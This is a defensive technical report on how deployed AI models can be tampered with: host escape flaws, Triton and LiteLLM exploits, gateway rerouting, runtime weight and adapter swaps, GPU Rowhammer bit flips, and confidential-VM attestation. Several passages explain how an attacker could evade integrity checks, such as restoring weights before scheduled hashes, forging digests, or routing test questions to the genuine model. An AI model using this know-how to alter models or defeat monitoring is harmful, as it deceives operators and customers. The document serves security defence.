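On 16 October, a day after the flaw became public, AlmaLinux was still testing its patched kernels. Yibelo had withheld the details of the last stage of his attack, which gave administrators some time. Patch delays like this are common. In November, The Hacker News' *Red Hat Patches 9.8-Rated Linux TCP RCE Flaw While Ubuntu Releases Fixes* (2026) reported that Red Hat had patched another networking flaw while Ubuntu was still testing its fixes for three long-term releases.

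### What a model server has to trust

A system's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. If the bank relies on virtual machines to keep other tenants away from its model, that base includes the processor, the hypervisor, and the host kernel's networking and storage code. In 2026, flaws turned up in three different parts of it.

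| Flaw | Location of the fault | Published |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5747 | A virtual device in Firecracker | April 2026 |
| CVE-2026-53359, "Januscape" | KVM's memory translation | July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-99999, "PwnEscape" | The host kernel's networking code | October 2026 |

OSV's *ALSA-2026:36957* (2026) describes the July flaw as a use-after-free, meaning the kernel kept using a piece of memory after releasing it. *Januscape and Bad Epoll* (Lukoshko, 2026) announced patched kernels for all affected versions of AlmaLinux and told users to restart after installing them.

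Restarting a host is disruptive for a provider of GPU servers. The provider can often move an ordinary virtual machine to another host without stopping it, but this is much harder when the virtual machine has a physical GPU attached. The provider then usually has to stop the model and load it again, which can be slow for a large model, as Kliukovkin's tests showed. A provider with thousands of busy GPUs may be tempted to postpone the restart.

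The bank can't fix this itself, because updating the kernel inside its virtual machine would leave the host's kernel unchanged. Normally the bank also can't verify from inside the virtual machine which kernel the host is running. It could put a deadline for security updates in its contract, or pay for a host it doesn't share.

A provider can also reduce the amount of host code that guests can reach. If each guest has a slice of a real network card, its packets bypass the host's networking code, and a hostile guest probably couldn't have exploited the October flaw. The provider would then rely on the card's firmware and the IOMMU, and would have to move its packet filtering. Vercel's firewall runs on the host so that code in the sandbox can't turn it off, but the host then has to process packets from hostile guests.

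### How far the case applies to AI models

Vercel's sandbox was not a model server, no GPU was involved, and nobody reached any weights. Vercel also lets strangers run any code they like, while customers of the bank's assistant can only send it questions. A customer would have to take over the inference server, and then probably the guest's kernel, before trying an escape like Yibelo's.

The case applies most directly to companies that rent out virtual machines with GPUs. An attacker can rent one and have root access in it from the start. If the host's Linux kernel processes the attacker's packets and lacks the fix, the attacker is in the same position as Yibelo was. According to The Hacker News, Vercel warned that almost every large cloud uses the same layer of the Linux kernel to separate its customers. No one had reported a real attack using the flaw when it became public.

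DepthFirst argues against containers on the grounds that AI has made kernel flaws too easy to find, and this also applies to virtual machines to some extent. A guest can reach less of the host's code, so there should be fewer flaws to find, but the one Yibelo found had gone unnoticed for well over a decade. For the bank, a virtual machine is still a much better boundary than a container, as long as someone keeps the host up to date.

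### The host's power over its guests

Virtual machines were not designed to protect a guest from its host. The hypervisor needs access to a guest's memory to save the machine to disk or move it elsewhere, and the host's administrator can use the same access for other purposes. While the bank's server was loading its weights, he could find real page 812 and change the toy model's 7 to a 5 without exploiting a flaw. Preventing this requires a processor that blocks the host's access to the guest's memory, as in a confidential virtual machine.

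## Changing a model through its running server

An attacker who takes over the inference server or the gateway, or who can send commands to either one, can serve customers a different model without controlling the host. Every file on disk can still be intact and every signature valid.

### The flaws in NVIDIA's Triton

Triton Inference Server is NVIDIA's open-source program for running models built with different AI frameworks. It passes each request to a component called a backend. The Python backend is one of the most popular, and several other backends depend on it. On 4 August 2025, Wiz disclosed three flaws in Triton, CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334. Used together, the flaws could let someone on the network take over the server without logging in.

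Triton's Python backend consists of two processes that exchange data through shared memory, a region that both can read and write. The region's name was supposed to stay private, but Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains that an error message could reveal it. Triton also lets clients use their own shared memory for inputs and outputs, to avoid copying large amounts of data. Triton didn't check that the region a client named belonged to that client, so a client who knew the private name could read and change the backend's internal data. Wiz saw several ways to use this access to gain full control but withheld the details.

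NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07 of both the server and the Python backend, about eleven weeks after Wiz reported them. Wiz says an attacker could use the flaws for "response manipulation", making the model's answers incorrect, biased or malicious. NVIDIA's description of the first flaw, reprinted in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), mentions "data tampering" but not the model's answers. Neither description reports an actual attack.

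If the bank ran its refund assistant on an unpatched Triton server, the attacker's code would run inside the program that handles the prompt, the weights and the reply. That code could alter any of these, even if the start-up checks described for KServe had passed hours earlier.

More flaws turned up in the same part of Triton. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes one that, combined with others, let an attacker run code as root. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (September 2025) lists another in the Python backend's shared memory, though NVIDIA expected that it would only crash the server.

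### The attacks on LiteLLM gateways

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that companies put between their applications and the models they use. It often holds the keys to a company's accounts with model providers. In August, Microsoft (2026) described three attacks on AI software, including one on a LiteLLM gateway. The attackers of that gateway probably combined two flaws. CVE-2026-42271 let a logged-in user run commands through a test function, and CVE-2026-48710, in a web library called Starlette, could let an outsider skip the login. According to the security company Brandefense, LiteLLM 1.83.7 fixed the first flaw, which CISA added to its list of actively exploited flaws on 8 June.

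The attackers copied provider keys and passwords from the gateway's process and used one of the passwords to read the gateway's database. They also prepared the machine for cryptocurrency mining and removed mining software that others had installed. Microsoft did not report that they altered any model or answer.

Other attacks on LiteLLM had similar aims. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the security company Darktrace found a LiteLLM gateway mining cryptocurrency in June, although the gateway had access to Amazon's hosted models. In October, an attacker published a malicious LiteLLM release, version 1.107.0. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes this attack, too, as credential theft. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that LiteLLM had accidentally exposed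 a key in May and never revoked it, and that the attacker used it to take control of the project's source-code repositories. Users downloaded the release about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which of Amazon's AI models the stolen accounts could use.

Stealing keys and mining cryptocurrency make money quickly and work against any company, while altering a model's answers is useful only to an attacker with a particular plan. This difference probably explains the attackers' choices better than any technical obstacle does.

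### What control of a gateway would permit

A gateway keeps a table that matches model names to servers. LiteLLM has a management function for adding models, which it later restricted so that only a team's administrators could create models for that team. The *Admin API Reference* for another gateway describes how an administrator can register a new server by giving its address, the models it offers and a priority. The gateway prefers servers with a higher priority, and the default is 50.

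Suppose the bank's gateway works this way. An attacker with administrative control registers his own server as a source of the refund assistant, with priority 51. Customers' questions now go to his machine, which runs the June version of the model, the one that can be talked into promising refunds. The September files on the bank's own server still produce the pinned digest, 30, and the supplier's signature is still valid, but that server no longer receives their questions.

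An idle server might make an engineer suspicious. If the attacker controlled the gateway's code as well as its settings, he could divert only one question in a hundred, or leave the routing alone and rewrite prompts or answers as they pass through. He could also send the bank's test questions to the genuine model, so that the comparison tests described by Zhou and colleagues would not detect the tampering.

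### Why servers can replace their own weights

An attacker may not need to exploit a flaw, because inference servers have built-in functions for changing a running model. These exist largely for reinforcement learning, in which a training program repeatedly adjusts a model's weights according to its results on tasks. Restarting the server after every adjustment would be slow. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) reports that loading a trillion-parameter model from disk took about 495 seconds.

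SGLang, an open-source inference server, can accept new weights while it is running. It can load them from disk, from the memory of a training program on the same machine, or from a training program elsewhere on the network. Weights loaded from disk must have the same architecture and size as the old ones, but a tampered copy of the bank's model would meet that condition. The caller can attach a version label, but the label can contain any text, so it doesn't prove which weights the server is using.

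Servers can also load adapters, which specialise a model without changing its original weights. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If W is a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the server in effect calculates with

W + BA

where B is a table of 1,000 by 8 numbers and A is one of 8 by 1,000. The adapter consists of B and A, so it has 16,000 numbers for a million weights, or 1.6%. Red Hat (2026) gives 1–2% as typical. For the toy model, an adapter that adds 0, −2 and 0 to the weights 2, 7 and 1 makes the server calculate with 2, 5 and 1. The weight file still has the digest 19.

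Red Hat treats adapters as a separate supply-chain risk. It reproduced an attack with a backdoored adapter on vLLM, another open-source inference server, using fictional pharmaceutical data and a harmless stand-in for the tool that would have sent the data out.

In vLLM, an administrator can replace an adapter while keeping its name, so applications that request that name get the new behaviour without being changed themselves. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* warns against loading adapters at runtime in production, except in "an isolated, fully trusted environment". An optional plugin can also download an adapter from Hugging Face when a request names one the server doesn't have. vLLM's developers call remote downloads insecure and unsuitable for production.

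### Who may call these functions

The default protections differ a great deal.

| Function | Default | Once enabled |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM: replace weights over the web interface | No login | The ordinary API key doesn't protect it |
| vLLM: load an adapter | Off | The ordinary API key protects it, if the operator has set one |
| vLLM: start a configured weight update over gRPC, a separate interface | Off | No login |
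| SGLang: replace weights or load an adapter | Refused | Needs a separate administrator's key |
| SGLang-Omni, a related server: replace weights | No login | The operator can require an administrator's key |

An API key in vLLM protects only certain groups of web addresses, and vLLM's *Security* lists the function for updating weights as one the key doesn't protect. Loading an adapter requires the same key as asking the model a question, so if the bank turned on adapter loading and gave its website that key, anyone who stole the key could do both.

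SGLang's separate key is the better design, but the code behind these functions has had flaws. On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published details of six flaws in SGLang. One, in a function for loading adapters, let an outsider run code without logging in. Another could allow code hidden in a pickle file to run when the server updated its weights. A third could reveal API keys on servers where the operator had set only the administrator's key. CERT/CC had been unable to coordinate with SGLang's maintainers, and no patch was available at publication.

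The bank serves a fixed model, so it should turn these functions off or block them. A company that needs them should let only one deployment program call them, over an internal network and with its own key. That program should verify a signature before each call, because the examples in vLLM's documentation identify an adapter by name and location, without a digest. Each change also needs two-person review.

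### Keeping administrative functions off the public network

vLLM's developers recommend putting a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests on the server's behalf, in front of vLLM and letting it pass on only an approved list of functions. This would keep outsiders away from the weight-update function. It would probably have stopped Wiz's attack on Triton too, provided that the list left out the function for registering shared memory.

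A proxy doesn't help if the flaw is in how the server handles ordinary questions, because the proxy has to let those through. It also doesn't stop an attacker who is already on the internal network. If the bank's gateway can reach every function of its inference server, an attacker who takes over the gateway can too.

Microsoft also recommends allowing a gateway to make outgoing connections only to the services it needs. In the bank's case, this would stop the gateway from sending questions to the attacker's machine, unless he could also change the network rules. He could still send them to a worse model at an approved provider.

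### Read-only files and fewer privileges

Another attack in Microsoft's report targeted RAGFlow, a program that lets language models search a company's documents. The attackers changed one of its start-up files so that hidden code would load every time the service started, and used that code to steal newly entered provider keys. A read-only file system would have blocked the change to the start-up file.

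As in any read-only container, memory and writable folders remain exposed. vLLM keeps compiled code and other data in a cache and loads them without checking their integrity. Some of the cache's file formats can run code, so an attacker who can write to the cache may be able to take over the server again after a restart.

Least privilege means giving a program only the rights its job requires. If Triton runs as an ordinary user, an attacker who exploits it doesn't immediately become root and has a harder time attacking the kernel or other programs. But the inference server has to read prompts, use the weights and write answers, so an attacker who hijacks it can still change the answers even under least privilege.

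Least privilege can achieve more for a gateway. The bank could allow the program that answers customers to read the routing table, but allow only a separate management program to change it. An attacker who took over the first program couldn't rewrite the table, although he could still make that program ignore it.

### Restarting from a verified image

Restarting the server from a verified image removes malicious code from its memory and discards changes to the container's own files. If the operator replaces the whole pod, the start-up check of the weights also runs again. A nightly restart would therefore limit many intrusions to a day. Restarting doesn't fix the flaw that let the attacker in, so the attacker can return, and it may erase evidence of the attack.

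Restarting from a clean image leaves anything stored outside that image unchanged. LiteLLM can keep its model settings in a database, so a false route stored there would still apply after a clean gateway started. Microsoft warns that the alteration to RAGFlow's start-up file could also survive a restart if the changed files remained in place.

Even the weights can survive a restart of the inference server. To make restarts faster, LMSYS introduced a program that keeps the weights in GPU memory, which cut loading time from 495 seconds to 0.63. Before reusing the weights, the new server checks that details such as the model's path, revision and quantization method match, but it doesn't check the weights themselves. The old server used the same memory, so if an attacker had altered the weights there, the new server would probably use the altered ones. After a suspected intrusion, the operator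 should restart this program too and reload the weights from verified files.

### Checking the weights while the model runs

SGLang-Omni can check live weights. According to SGLang's *RL Admin Control*, it computes a SHA-256 digest from the name, number format, shape and raw bytes of each tensor, which is a block of weights. It then combines the tensor digests into one digest for each process that holds part of the model. The server can't answer questions during a full check. Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry shows that hashing on the GPU can shorten this interruption.

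The operator also needs a correct digest to compare against and, as with Sentry, can't get it from the supplier's signature on the files. The bank could compute its own reference digest immediately after a verified start, and would need a new one after every approved update.

An attacker can restore the original weights before the next check. If the bank checks once an hour and he swaps the weights for ten minutes at a random time, the chance that a check falls within those ten minutes is one in six.

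An attacker who controls the inference server doesn't have to restore the weights, because he can make the server report the expected digest. A separate process could do the hashing, since LMSYS's program shows that two processes can share one copy of the weights in GPU memory. But the hijacked server could leave that copy untouched and run an altered one elsewhere.

Even an accurate check of the weights misses changes to the system prompt, the server's code and the gateway's routing. In the example with priority 51, it would confirm that the bank's model is intact while customers talk to another one. But it can detect altered weights whatever the cause, including errors that an attacker causes in the GPU's memory chips.

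## Changing a model by flipping bits in GPU memory

An attacker can change a model's weights in GPU memory without writing to them. Memory chips have a physical weakness called Rowhammer, which lets a program alter someone else's data by reading its own data very quickly. Researchers have known about it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. In 2025 a group at the University of Toronto first used it to damage models running on an NVIDIA graphics card.

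### How reading one row can change another

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip must refresh every row many times a second. To read a cell, the chip activates its whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. If a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. On the first card the Toronto group attacked, flipping a bit took at least 12,300 activations.

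The usual memory access controls don't prevent this attack, because the attacker only uses his own memory. Manufacturers have built defences into memory chips to detect rows that are accessed unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows early, but researchers have repeatedly found access patterns that these defences miss.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Many models store their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. In the FP16 format, one bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent and ten hold the mantissa, which gives the number's finer digits. For ordinary values, the number is

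(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + mantissa/1024)

The weight 0.5 is 2^−1, so its exponent field contains 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first of those five bits changes the field to 11110, or 30, and the weight to 2^15, or 32,768. Flipping any other bit changes the weight much less.

| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | about 0.5005 |
| Seventh mantissa bit from the bottom | 0.53125 |
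| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |

In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with an eight-bit exponent, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. A model's layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, so one weight that large can dominate the sum.

### Eight flips on one graphics card

In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar tested three NVIDIA GPUs and flipped bits on only one, the RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out. It has GDDR6 memory, a type designed for graphics cards. The researchers tested four banks, which are sections of a memory chip, for about 30 hours each and found eight bit flips in total.

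They then tried four of these flips on five image classifiers running on the same card as the attacker's program. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight and ruined every model. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.66% to 0.10%, and ResNet50's from 80.26% to as little as 0.02%. The paper describes the damage as drops of 56% to 80%, but these are percentage points, and each model lost more than 99% of its original accuracy. The other two flips hit the mantissa and lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

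The accuracy figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, although on average eight attempts were enough for a 99% loss. The attack also relied on a memory manager that immediately gives memory freed by one program to the next program that requests it.

A classifier that is wrong 999 times out of 1,000 is easy to notice. If the same thing happened to the bank's refund assistant, customers would probably get gibberish, and reloading the weights would remove the flip. An attacker who wants the assistant to promise refunds needs finer control, which is possible in principle. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) cites earlier Rowhammer attacks that planted a backdoor in a neural network with a single flip and made language models in GPU memory answer requests they would normally refuse. But such attacks need flips in particular places,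 and an attacker with only eight flips has few to choose from.

### From a few flips to the whole machine

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that a GPU's page tables are a much better target for bit flips than the weights. These tables, which the GPU keeps in its own memory, determine what physical memory each program can reach. An ordinary program on an A6000 used bit flips to corrupt its own page table. It could then read and write all of the card's memory, including the weights of other programs' models, without further flips.

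The researchers used this access to alter one branch, an instruction that decides which code runs next, in NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, which models use for much of their arithmetic. The accuracy of the same five classifiers fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%, the rate expected from random guessing among 1,000 categories. Their running time changed by less than 7%. The attack changed no weights, so even checking the weights on the GPU would not have revealed it. The paper calls the attack stealthy, which is true of the altered code, but a model reduced to guessing is easy to notice. The researchers didn't demonstrate a subtler change, such as one that would affect only certain answers, though their access to the memory would have allowed it.

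The researchers also became root on the host. The IOMMU limited the GPU to the part of main memory that NVIDIA's driver had set aside for it, but the driver used the data there without checking it, so false data from the GPU could corrupt the host's kernel. The researchers recommend that the driver treat everything it receives from the GPU as untrusted. Until it does, any program allowed to use the GPU could take over the host, even on a machine with a single customer.

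Two other teams reported similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, in spring 2026. Both attacks took control of the host, but only with the IOMMU turned off. The IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

### How error correction works and fails

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting memory, as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports. This memory stores a few extra bits with the data and uses them to find and repair errors.

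For example, suppose a memory stores four bits in a square, with 1 0 in the top row and 1 1 in the bottom row. It also records whether each row and column contains an odd or even number of ones. Here the top row and right column are odd, and the bottom row and left column are even. If the top right bit flips to 1, the records for the top row and right column no longer match the stored bits. The faulty bit must be where that row and column cross, so the memory flips it back.

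If both bits in the top row flip, both column checks fail but both row checks pass. No single flip could cause this, so the memory detects an error but can't repair it. If every bit flips except the bottom right one, the square becomes 0 1 over 0 1, and only the bottom row and right column fail their checks. This looks exactly like a single flip at the bottom right, so the memory flips the only bit that was still correct, which leaves all four bits wrong and every check passing.

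The error correction on NVIDIA's workstation cards has the same limits. It repairs one flip in a block and detects two, but three can get past it. It would have stopped GPUHammer, which produced only single flips. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues found that error correction slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory, or about 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes. The GPUBreach paper identifies two cloud providers that left it off by default, probably because of the slowdown and lost memory.

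### GPUThor

In August 2026 the Toronto group announced GPUThor, an attack that causes so many bit flips that some fall within the same block. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares the attack with earlier ones.

| Attack | Cards | Flips per gigabyte, error correction off | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 | Ruined image classifiers |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 | Control of the host, IOMMU off |
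| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 | Control of the host, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 | Control of the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,768 to 377,552 | Control of the host, error correction and IOMMU on |

With error correction off, the researchers found 387 cases of two flips and two cases of three flips within 16 bytes, the block size that NVIDIA's error correction appears to use. Most were on the A5000, which had about one pair for every 300 flips. Because error correction wasn't running, these figures are a forecast of the errors it would have to handle.

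The researchers could test error correction directly only on their own A6000, because the other cards were rented and the provider didn't let customers turn it on. In four banks they caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one triple flip that it repaired wrongly, as in the toy example. Each error it couldn't repair stopped every program on the card until a reset, and the attack caused about one such crash an hour. If each reset took 18 minutes, the card would be unavailable for more than a fifth of the time.

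The single silent error was enough for an attacker to gain root access to the host, even with the IOMMU on. Detected errors were also enough when the IOMMU was off, because the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting them.

Error correction still made the attack much harder. The researchers could take over a host with an A6000 in about a minute without it, but with it they needed about four days to find suitable flips, and they assumed that no other customer was using the card. An operator with vulnerable cards should therefore turn error correction on, but can't rely on it alone. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the attack code would become public on 15 November.

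### Server GPUs and high-bandwidth memory

The largest models mostly run on server GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips next to the processor. GPUHammer caused no bit flips on the A100 and GPUThor caused none on the A30, both of which use HBM. GPUThor also caused none on several cards with GDDR6 graphics memory, including the A10, L4 and L40, so GDDR6 alone doesn't make a card vulnerable. As of November 2026, Yamamoto and Matsuura knew of no Rowhammer flips on a GPU with HBM.

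HBM isn't immune to bit flips, though. In *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun and Osseiran (2023) caused flips in six HBM2 chips on laboratory test boards. They also found that a modern chip had undocumented defences against Rowhammer, which may be one reason the attacks on GPUs have failed. Newer memory, such as HBM3, corrects some errors inside the chip, which hides single flips but might not stop three at once.

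For now, the bank's model is safer on a server GPU. It is hard to say how much safer, because a failed attack may only mean that nobody has found the right access pattern. Better attacks raised the number of bit flips on the A6000 from 16 per gigabyte in 2025 to more than 114,000 a year later.

All the GPU attacks also require the attacker to run his own program on the card. A customer of the bank's assistant would first have to break into the inference server, where he could change the answers without Rowhammer. The more likely attacker is another tenant of the same card, or someone who controls a less important program on it.

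### Flips outside the weights

Besides the weights, GPU memory holds other data that affects a model's answers. When many requests begin with the same system prompt, vLLM processes the prompt once and caches the intermediate results. Every later request with that prompt reads the same copy, so a single flipped bit in that copy can affect many customers.

Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated such flips in software with Qwen3-8B, a small language model. They mostly flipped the sign bit or the top mantissa bit, because flipping the top exponent bit could make the answers incoherent and reveal the attack. Flipping the mantissa bit made about 0.3% of correct answers to trivia questions wrong, compared with 3.8% for harder multiple-choice questions. Most of the wrong answers looked like the model's ordinary mistakes.

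In another test, the model had a system prompt that forbade medical advice. With 11 of 30 mantissa flips, it refused at least one request as instructed and then made a medical claim. This happened on only two of the 100 test requests, and an attacker couldn't have chosen which ones. Still, the bank's assistant could fail in the same way, by saying that it can't promise refunds and then promising one.

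Their earlier paper, *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), proposed computing a checksum of each cached block and verifying it before every use. This caught all 120 simulated flips and hardly slowed the server. The researchers sent vLLM's maintainers a patch in April 2026, but the maintainers declined it because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. Their objection is reasonable, since the attack needs a vulnerable GPU shared by untrusted tenants, and nobody has yet caused a real flip in a long-lived prompt cache. But the check adds little overhead and would also catch accidental memory errors.

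A flip in the host's ordinary memory can also disrupt a model. *JITterFlip* (2026) describes real Rowhammer attacks on the code that a host's processor uses to direct work on the GPU. One flip raised the time for a request to Qwen3 from 0.85 seconds to 106 seconds without changing the answer. Other flips worsened four models' predictions. Error correction on the GPU does not stop these attacks, because they leave the GPU's memory intact.

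### Why file checks miss a flip and what repeated checks cost

Like other changes made in memory, a bit flip leaves the model's files and their signature intact, and it happens after the start-up check has passed. Investigators have no changed file to examine, and reloading the weights overwrites the evidence in memory.

The operator can hash the weights again while the model runs. With hourly checks, a flip at a random moment goes unnoticed for half an hour on average. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes hashing on the GPU, as Sentry does, because a CPU can need several minutes for a 100-gigabyte model. A GPU that reads its memory at one terabyte per second needs at least a tenth of a second to read such a model. Hashing adds to that time, but checking every few minutes becomes realistic.

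Repeated hashing works well against isolated bit flips like those in GPUHammer, which stay in place until something overwrites them. It is much weaker against GPUBreach, where the attacker can write anywhere in GPU memory and can therefore evade the checks in much the same way as someone who has hijacked the inference server.

*SILK* (2026) proposes an AI chip that verifies weights and intermediate results each time they arrive from memory. For a small Qwen model, these checks added 0.41% to the time needed to read the weights, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional design. That is less overhead than error correction adds on the A6000, but SILK is a proposal for future chips and can't protect a card the bank already uses.

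### NVIDIA's advice and cards with one tenant

NVIDIA revised its advice in August 2026, according to a summary by OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research. NVIDIA now tells customers not to treat error correction as a complete defence. It also advises them to turn on the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each GPU. For greater assurance, it recommends its data-centre products. A driver update alone can't fully fix the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

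According to the notice, a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route from the GPU to the host. It is safer to assume that it only limits the route, because GPUBreach and GPUThor both took over a host with the IOMMU on.

Monitoring corrected memory errors takes little effort and could be quite effective. The bits that flip differ from card to card, so an attacker has to search for them on the card he wants to attack. With error correction on, four days of searching should add many corrected errors to the card's counter. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter largely stops rising after a few thousand errors, so an operator should react to a sudden increase rather than wait for a high total.

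The bank can keep other customers away from its model's memory by renting whole GPUs. If it rents a slice of a server GPU instead, it still doesn't share a memory bank with other tenants. Lin and colleagues expect this separation to stop attacks like GPUHammer, but the GPUBreach researchers list its effect on their own attack as unknown. The RTX A6000 can't be divided into such slices.

Even if the bank has a card to itself, an attacker could use one of the bank's other programs. A data-analysis job with a compromised library would have all the access that GPUBreach requires, so the bank shouldn't run data-analysis jobs on the card that serves its refund assistant.

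## Keeping the host out with confidential virtual machines and GPUs

A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) protects a guest from the host's administrator, who could otherwise change a model in the guest's memory. The processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and prevents the host from altering that memory unnoticed. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA extended the protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation (including the H100) and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation (including the B200).

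Suppose the bank rents a server with Intel processors and eight B200s, and runs its refund assistant in a TDX virtual machine. The bank trusts Intel and NVIDIA but not the server's owner. It has encrypted the weights and will release the key only to a machine that proves which software it started.

### From power-on to a measured launch

The server's owner first switches each GPU to confidential mode and resets it. NVIDIA explains in its 2023 white paper on the H100 that the reset locks the GPU's memory until the card's firmware has wiped it. The card runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The card then sets up a firewall that blocks the host from accessing the protected part of the GPU's memory and most of the GPU's control registers.

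The host's hypervisor still manages the machine, so it creates the confidential VM and loads the guest's start-up software. The TDX module, an Intel program that the processor shields from the host, measures this software. The host can load different software, but that changes the measurement.

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how AMD's processors turn many pages of memory into one measurement. For each page, a small security processor on the chip computes

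new digest = SHA-384(old digest, digest of the page, address, type, permissions)

Each result goes into the next calculation, so even loading the same pages in a different order changes the final digest.

When the guest starts, its NVIDIA driver establishes a shared secret with each GPU and derives encryption keys from it. The host relays the messages between them but can't work out the secret from those messages.

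### How the bank checks the machine

The bank runs a program called a verifier on a computer it trusts. The verifier sends the confidential VM a random number. The VM creates a key pair for an encrypted connection and asks the processor for an attestation that includes a digest of the random number and the new public key. Because the digest covers the random number, the verifier can tell that the attestation is fresh. It also covers the public key, so the verifier can tell that the connection ends inside the attested machine. If the key were left out, the host could forward a genuine attestation from one machine while the bank talked to another.

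The processor's report covers the guest's measurement, the TDX module and the data that the guest supplied. A second protected Intel program checks the report and signs a version that outsiders can verify. The verifier checks that the signature leads back to Intel, which proves only that the hardware is genuine. An attacker can buy genuine hardware too, so the verifier also compares the measurement with one that the bank computed in advance. To compute it, the bank must rebuild its start-up software bit for bit, since even a different timestamp inside a program would change the measurement. The verifier should also reject outdated firmware and any machine with debugging switched on.

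The GPUs need their own check. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced it on an H100:

1. A checking program inside the confidential VM collects the certificates that link the GPU to NVIDIA. They start from a key that NVIDIA burned into the chip at the factory.
2. The program substitutes its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, in case a manipulated driver supplied a false one, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the others.
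3. The GPU sends a signed report with 64 measurement records, which contain digests of components such as its firmware and settings.
4. The program downloads the expected values from NVIDIA and compares them. If any value differs, the GPU fails.
5. If everything matches, the guest can mark the GPU as ready.

The bank has to trust the result this program reports. It can do so because the processor measured the program as part of the start-up software. With eight GPUs, the program runs the check eight times.

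### From the key to the first answer

If the checks succeed, the bank sends the decryption key over the encrypted connection. The guest reads the weights from disk and decrypts them in its protected memory. The GPU can't read that memory directly, so the driver encrypts the weights again and puts them in a bounce buffer, an area of memory that the guest, the host and the GPU can all use. The GPU fetches them and decrypts them into its own protected memory.

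The host can see and change everything in the bounce buffer, but each message carries a tag computed with the secret key. If the host changes a byte, the tag no longer matches. The sender and receiver also count messages, so an old message fails if the host resends it.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports speeds of about 10 gigabytes per second on this route in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without protection. At these speeds, copying 140 gigabytes to one GPU takes 14 to 40 seconds instead of about 3. This delay is minor compared with the 40 minutes Kliukovkin's test server needed to download a model of that size.

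If the customer's encrypted connection ends inside the confidential VM, the host never sees her question about her refund or the answer in readable form. If an ordinary gateway decrypts the question first, whoever controls the gateway can still change it.

### Weights that the launch measurement leaves out

The launch measurement usually doesn't cover the weights. In the typical AMD set-up that Asad and colleagues describe, it covers the firmware, the kernel, a small start-up file system, the kernel's command line and the processor's initial state. It leaves out disks that the guest attaches later, and TDX has the same gap. The bank keeps its weights on such a disk, which the host controls.

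Encrypting the disk doesn't solve this. Suppose the bank used the same key for the June version of its model, the one that customers could talk into promising refunds, and the host kept a copy of the encrypted June disk. If the host puts that disk back, the start-up software is unchanged, so the measurement is correct, the bank releases the key, and the June model starts.

The bank can prevent this with dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks every block of a disk against a tree of digests. The bank puts the tree's top digest on the kernel's command line, which the launch measurement covers. In the toy example, the September files have the digests 19, 10 and 8, and the top digest is 30. If the host swaps two entries in the tokenizer, the kernel computes 7 instead of 8 when it reads that file and refuses to use it. If the host also changes the 30 on the command line to the matching 27, the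 launch measurement changes and the bank withholds the key. The kernel checks each block when reading it from the disk, so the host can't change the file between the check and the read.

Alternatively, the measured software could contain the supplier's public key and check a signature on the weights. The bank could then update the model without computing a new launch measurement, but the June version would pass unless the software also checked the version. TDX has registers to which the guest can add measurements after launch, so the guest could instead record a digest of the weight files there before requesting the key.

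### How AMD stops a host from remapping memory

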